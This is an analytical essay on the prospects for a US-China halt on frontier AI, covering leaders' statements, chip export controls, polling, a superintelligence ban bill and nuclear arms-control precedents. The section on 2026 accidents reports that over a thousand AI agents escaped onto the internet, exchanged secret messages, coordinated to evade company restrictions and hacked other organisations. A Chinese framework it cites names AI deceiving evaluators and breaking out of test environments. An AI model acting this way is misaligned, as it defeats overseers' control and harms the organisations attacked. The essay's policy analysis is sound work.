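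Neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the U.S. government broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

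A halt would need similar arrangements, because a government can hardly assure a rival that its companies are complying if it doesn't know what they are doing. But the channel is for incidents, so officials would use it after something had gone wrong. The early steps that Scher and colleagues sketched include warning the other country before a large training run, which is considerably more intrusive because it would give a rival advance notice of a new system.

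### American statements on slowing down

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that the United States is winning. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump played down the idea and said "whoever wins AI, wins". In November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

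In the same week, however, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and later spoke of "joint guardrails" with China without saying what they were. These statements are compatible if his objection is to rule by an international body. The draft agreement might overcome that objection, since it gives the United States a veto over everything important. His concern about lost value would be harder to address, because much of the value of AI companies rests on the hope of better systems, which a halt would postpone indefinitely.

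Bessent gave the administration's most careful account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared testing methods would be useful to a future body that had to decide when a halt could end, but Bessent presented them as a way for the two countries to manage risk while they went on competing.

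Bessent had been blunter in September, when he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). This is close to assuming that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, and Katzke and Futerman found that a rational state would race under that assumption. If Bessent means this literally, telling him that AI might kill everyone would not be enough to persuade him to support a treaty. He would also need to believe that a treaty made a Chinese breakthrough less likely than an American disaster.

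### Chinese statements on slowing down

In response to Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The editors of the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The Los Angeles Times reported both responses in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*.

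Halt advocates should probably give Guo's answer more weight than the editorial, because he was speaking for a ministry. He complained about hostility towards China but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. The editorial is evidence of how easily a proposal that includes chip restrictions can be presented to Chinese readers as an attack. Amodei's essay was also a poor test of Chinese views on a halt, because he proposed pacing rather than a halt and wanted to keep China behind during it.

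Other parts of the Chinese state seem more worried about AI itself. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes a safety framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework lists AI improving itself, deceiving its evaluators and breaking out of test environments as risks, and calls for developers to check safety during training.

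Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory. The framework still marks a change since Geneva, where Chinese delegates treated similar worries as academic. Halt advocates need Chinese leaders to share these concerns. Some Chinese technical officials now do, but they work at the level of standards committees, far below Xi.

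Xi has mostly talked about human control. During the Washington visit he said that AI must develop under it, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's phrase is broad enough that a government could cite it to justify stopping development until researchers knew how to control the result, or to justify the rules it already has. Beijing has been more specific in opposing measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. A halt today would do that, even if it bound both countries equally.

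### Chip controls as an obstacle

To stay ahead in AI, the United States refuses to sell China its most advanced chips. A halt would stop the race while the United States was still ahead, so a Chinese official could easily see it as the next step in the same policy. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, says that "an obvious question" from Beijing's perspective is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power.

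On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese firms had been using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting, requires companies headquartered outside the United States to get a licence before shipping such chips to Brazil or to any of four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Bessent, who has led much of the work on the AI dialogue, had complained a week earlier that the Commerce Department was too slow in restricting Nvidia chips.

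The controls may also be reducing what the United States could offer in return for a halt. The draft agreement relies partly on access to chips to attract members. Chinese commentators tend to argue that more restrictions will push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent similarly told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they built their own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is below Nvidia's top tier but is the best chip China can buy with a licence. Bessent thinks the Chinese industry is many years behind. If it catches up, an offer of American chips will be worth much less.

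Chip controls are open to bargaining. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Both sides then shelved these measures under a trade truce. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen trip, and he has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Since Trump is prepared to trade chip restrictions for rare earths, he could also trade them for limits on AI training.

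Many American officials would distrust that bargain because Washington now thinks that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations over hacking put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China wins concessions by saying it is behind. American negotiators may therefore suspect a trap in a request to relax the controls, and Sullivan said Chinese negotiators may suspect one in a proposed halt.

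### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement.

The promise appears only in Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was missing from every written statement after the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's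 Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has publicly said how anyone would monitor compliance.

When asked how the United States could limit military AI with China and still win the race, Bessent answered that these were two very different matters. He said the promise had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Bessent had more to gain than any other official from presenting Shenzhen as a success, yet he stressed that it placed no limit on development. That matters more for a halt than the vagueness of the promise, which diplomats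 could fix at another meeting.

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders already have trade issues to settle there, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, thinks talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She says Chinese officials can see the Americans fighting among themselves and "don't really know who they can talk to".

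### First steps, or nearly the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

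Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". A commentary on the May summit from China's Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

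The two governments' agreements so far fit McGuire's view somewhat better. In three years they have moved from one promise about how to use AI to a broader one, and added a channel for accidents. If they were moving towards limits on development, one might expect the published terms of the dialogue to mention training runs by now, but they do not. Sisson's best evidence is that the talks have become sturdier. Export controls took over the conversation in Geneva, but when a new control took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi responded by saying that the two sides should manage their differences and prevent escalation.

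McGuire was also describing the current relationship, which can quickly improve or worsen. Mythos improved the prospects for talks within weeks. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January, and says that time to preserve the present calm is running out.

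## Whether public alarm and accidents create political will

Halt advocates concede that governments don't yet want a halt, but expect persuasion or a frightening event to change that. The period since October 2025 is a reasonable test of that expectation, because campaigners and AI researchers have repeatedly warned the public and AI systems have broken into other organisations' computers.

### How many people want to stop

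The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting any ban, also had the support of the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. That month the institute published a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, including supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' fears of extreme risks, and 30% then said that nobody should ever develop it.

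Other pollsters asked about a pause or a ban in 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked voters to choose between two policies at a time. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll about a bill in Congress. Irtafax's Ukrainian-language *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a poll that Public First ran for Politico in six Western countries.

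| Pollster | When and whom | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
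| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | Sept 2026, over 1,300 US likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Public First, via Irtafax | Sept 2026, over 2,000 people in each country | Pausing work on more powerful AI, or continuing it | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose safety standards instead. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules. But the standards on offer included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and halt advocates think nobody knows how to build those. Choosing the standards doesn't show what voters would want if the guardrails didn't work. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they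 can show that they control it, although people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

Majorities of American voters have favored caution on AI even when pollsters mentioned competition with China. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten preferred care (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority supported stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Competition with China does change some minds, though. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a partisan pollster, asked people the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly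 as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits.

A careful approach is much milder than a halt, however. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Public First found that 44% of Trump's 2024 voters favored a pause and 40% favored continuing, but nearly half said America must not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

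How much Americans care about leading in AI depends on how the question is worded. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 only 43% called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important. People who want to slow down and also stay ahead could have both under an agreement that bound China, but the survey questions that mention China mostly measure how people feel about the United States slowing down alone.

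### Worry that does not decide votes

In May and June 2026 the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI in their top two, about 2% expected extinction and ranked it there. On these rounded figures, roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else.

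This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that leaders convinced of the danger would act to stop it. But someone who tells a pollster that extinction is likely may not be convinced in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares mean, and a voter has far less power than a president. Some people may also think that trying to stop AI development is pointless. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, or that it should be developed only once it was safe and controllable, yet 67% expected someone to develop it.

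Politicians know that other issues matter more to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% named AI and data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. They were about right, as less than 1% of voters in an October New York Times and Siena poll named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

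In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but roughly nine in ten voters nationally said the same about government corruption in exit polls published by CBS News (2026). Much of the anger was also about the data centres themselves. Earlier in the year, CBS found that people disliked having one nearby because of its effect on the environment and local resources (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

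Blocking new data centres would limit American compute, so public anger over them could slow frontier AI even if nobody intends a halt. But companies could still train larger models on their existing machines, or build elsewhere. Cato notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

### A bill to ban superintelligence and a new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. People who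 broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The pause could be much shorter than the halt Scher and colleagues want, since it would end once the agency had clear rules and a way to review models. The ban, however, might cover AI that people already use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the company's president said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Lawyers could argue for years about whether such a model was legal under the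 ban.

The November midterms improved the bill's prospects a little. Democrats won both chambers, and the new senators include Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed, who supports a ban on superintelligence, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who won despite hundreds of millions of dollars in spending by technology donors. Elon Musk alone spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. These wins may make politicians less afraid of the industry, although Trump's unpopularity and the economy probably mattered much more to the result.

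From January, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. In late November, Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027, Common Dreams reports.

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Unless he changes his mind, he can prevent a halt until his term ends in January 2029. Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto, and Congress itself cannot negotiate with China.

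### What the 2026 accidents changed

The July break-in at Hugging Face was close to what safety researchers had warned about. Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that by October companies had also disclosed intrusions at research institutions and several government agencies.

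Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead still at Anthropic, said the risk from current models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

The White House responded with a voluntary accord. Major AI companies signed it in September, agreeing to internal and external reviews. Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, but Congress went into recess for the elections with none likely to advance soon.

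States and towns did more, though much of it began before July and had little to do with AI escaping control. State legislators have introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering bans on building data centres, but that the bills making real progress were generally modest. In November, voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres, including 21 in Ohio. Neither Washington nor any state halted frontier development.

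Public opinion on the pace of AI seems to have barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans held that view in February. In late September, after the break-in and the later disclosures, 64% told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small change, but a large rise in alarm would probably have shown up.

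What people fear about AI also affects how politicians respond. In an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. A government can respond to fear of hacking by paying for better defences or punishing careless companies, without stopping anyone from training a larger model.

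### Were the warnings too small?

Halt advocates can reasonably say that these accidents were too small to test their theory. Most voters lost nothing because of them, and politicians rarely take expensive action over damage that voters haven't felt. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that AI will become a priority for voters only after a crisis.

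A sceptic can reply that the warning was unusually clear. AI agents escaped, cooperated and attacked outsiders, but the federal government's main response was an accord that companies could ignore. A bigger accident might lead to a similarly weak response, or to the army taking over AI development and speeding it up. Waiting for one is also dangerous, because an event large enough to change Trump's mind might come too late or be the catastrophe itself. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

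The fact that no halt followed does little to settle this, because hardly anyone expected one so soon. Suppose an optimist would have given a halt a 5% chance after the summer's accidents, and a sceptic 1%. Seeing no halt favours the sceptic by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.04$$

The lack of a binding federal law on frontier AI is more informative. If the optimist had given such a law a 50% chance of passing by now and the sceptic had given it 20%, its absence shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5). These figures are invented, but a modest shift towards the sceptics seems about right.

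A fairer test would be an accident that killed many people or shut down a power grid. If halt advocates are right, Congress would respond within about a year by giving officials the power to stop a training run, and the US government would propose limits on training to China. If only the law followed, that would show that alarm can produce strong domestic rules, but an international halt also needs China's participation. If the government responded only with another voluntary accord, some lawsuits and more money for cyber defence, it would be hard to keep believing that a frightening event will create the political will for a halt.

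The new Congress will be an earlier, smaller test. If Democratic leaders hold a vote in 2027 on the Sanders and Casar bill, or on any bill that would let officials block a training run, persuasion will have had some effect, even if Trump vetoes the bill. The sceptics will have a stronger case if those leaders spend the session on data centres and children's use of chatbots.

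## Nuclear arms control as a precedent

Halt advocates and their critics both cite nuclear weapons more than any other precedent, but draw opposite lessons. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity has done a pretty good job at managing nuclear proliferation". They add that many experts expected a large nuclear war after 1945 and that none has happened. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* begins with the claim that a "nonproliferation treaty didn't stop the spread of nukes" and that a similar one won't rein in AI.

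Yudkowsky and Soares judge nuclear arms control by the years without a nuclear war, while the Free Beacon judges it by the number of countries with the bomb. Neither measure quite fits a halt on frontier AI, which would have to stop the two most powerful countries from building something that nobody has yet. Governments have come close to trying that with nuclear weapons only once, in 1946, when the United States had a handful of bombs and no other country had any.

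### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's agreement. Two months later a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers, finished a plan for the commission to consider. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan as radical. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a UN body to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. National governments would keep only power stations and civilian research. The UN body would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to depend more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

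President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it a good deal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission on 14 June (quoted in Williams 2005). His version promised swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto that could have blocked it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them for most of the process.

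Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Soviet officials objected to the order of events in Baruch's plan because they would have to reveal where their mines and plants were, and the United States could then abandon the plan and keep both the information and its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism. He said that Moscow's only leverage was American ignorance of Soviet research and uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted Moscow to give up both before the United States decided whether to commit itself. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN body, which is why it insisted on the veto.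 Stalin also did not want foreign inspectors travelling around a closed country, where they might find targets for an attack.

When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

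Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that "failure was overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought their monopoly was useful and would last, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of a deal, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power between the two countries.

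They also find it amazing that the idea got so far. Within ten months of Hiroshima, a plan to put the most powerful weapon in the world under international ownership had become official American policy. Halt advocates can fairly cite this against the claim that no American government would ever consider such a plan. But some of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted international control only if the United States didn't have to compromise on anything important, and they dropped the idea when the Soviet Union refused.

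The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids some of Baruch's mistakes by giving both powers a veto, stopping both at the same time, and leaving chips with their owners. This fits the lesson in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Amodei's pacing plan, which would preserve the American lead, is closer to Baruch's, and Chinese officials have objected to it much as Soviet officials objected to Baruch's.

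### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is much less ambitious. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to build any. In return, the five promise to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have mostly kept the first promise but not the second.

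The International Atomic Energy Agency checks on members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons. Its inspectors track the nuclear material at reactors and enrichment plants and look for any that is missing. These checks, known as safeguards, at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty but concealed the extent of its nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, though only in countries that accept those powers.

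In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Sixty years later there are nine, an impressive result for a technology from the 1940s, although nobody knows how many countries would have built a bomb without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some never wanted one, and Kennedy's forecast may have been high because he was arguing for action.

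The Washington Free Beacon argues that American power did far more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of America's allies went without them because they expected the United States to defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and for similar reasons many South Koreans now want a bomb and Japanese politicians discuss the subject openly. The article says that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force. That is slightly unfair to the treaty, because Israel probably had its first weapons before then, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

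The critics are probably right that the security guarantees mattered a great deal, but their effect is hard to separate from the treaty's. A guarantee gives a country less reason to want a bomb, and safeguards give it some confidence that its neighbours aren't building one. A country with only one of the two might well have decided differently.

Something similar might work for smaller countries under a halt on AI. The United States and China could promise to protect them from anyone who tried to build a superintelligence, in practice by stopping the attempt. But nobody can protect the United States or China in that way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required very little of the strongest countries, which already had the bomb and shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for two superpowers keeping other countries out of frontier AI,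 but not for getting the superpowers themselves to stop.

There is also the matter of how many failures a treaty can survive. Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty is a success, because the world has managed to live with nine. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it could not live with a single superintelligence. Suppose twenty countries could build one, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to a halt for as long as necessary. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty comply is

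$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Countries' decisions would not really be independent, since the draft agreement has the great powers control the supply of chips and, as a last resort, use force. Even so, a halt would have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. The draft's rules on withdrawal are meant to prevent a country from leaving the way North Korea left that treaty.

### Limits on American and Soviet weapons

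Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are closer to what a halt needs, because they restricted the strongest countries. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first such limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation. The agreement capped the number of launchers, and each side counted the other's by satellite, so no inspectors had to visit. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the different result to better satellites. The Soviet Union had also been well behind in 1964 and had roughly caught up by 1972, which probably made a cap easier for it to accept.

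The first SALT agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in cutting arsenals, but says it prepared the way for treaties that did, and showed that bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake. Later treaties seem to support this reading. In 1987, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of land-based missiles and allowed each side to send inspectors into the other's country. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons and also relied on inspectors.

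The last in the series was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) says each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never fully resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year later, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. By then the two sides had abandoned the INF Treaty, as well as a treaty on conventional forces in Europe and another that allowed surveillance flights.

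New START expired in February 2026, and no binding agreement has replaced it. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Trump wants a new treaty to include China, but Beijing says it is too early because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants negotiators to take account of British and French weapons, and France has decided to build more and stop disclosing how many it has. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should already have begun and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

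Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. Such statements can therefore lead to treaties, but the Shenzhen statement does not limit any country's weapons.

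Sceptics of arms control think that violations are the larger problem. NIPP (2026), an American think tank with hawkish views on nuclear weapons, argues that Washington is reluctant to act when opponents cheat because it wants to protect negotiations. The history of the INF Treaty supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. The delay was tolerable because both countries had plenty of other nuclear weapons. Under a halt on AI, a cheat might need far less than five years. In Gan's main example, the leader had at most 12 months to notice a secret project and restart.

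### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals enter expensive arms races when they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A government can ease that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it often refuses because inspectors may also learn things that would help its rival in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that one side is tempted to exploit what it has learned.

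Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet he continued to obstruct inspectors. The agency that had concealed the weapons also protected him, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

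The same trade-off affected governments that were much less secretive. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers were able to limit their battleships because spies could count ships that took years to build in open dockyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces. That would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

Their mathematical model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. A government keeps its promise if

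$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

This condition leaves out the discount on future gains. $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the two sides' combined gain from having a deal. $G$ is how much better off a government is if it arms successfully than if it is caught and punished, and $k$ is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the benefit of complying that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the incentive to cheat.

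A stricter limit can be harder to agree on, as some invented numbers show. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10%, $S$ is 10 and $k$ is 1. If an agreement leaves each side with a hundred nuclear weapons, secretly building more might be worth 50, and monitoring has to catch about 33% of attempts. If the agreement allows none, a country that secretly built an arsenal would have the only one and might gain 90, so monitoring has to catch about 78%. If inspections that catch more than 60% would expose too many other secrets, the two countries could agree on a hundred weapons each but not on zero.

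This counts against a halt on superintelligence, which is a limit of zero. But $G$ depends on what leaders believe, and it is negative if they expect a superintelligence to kill their own people. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect arguing about $G$, while Scher and colleagues focus mostly on $\tau$.

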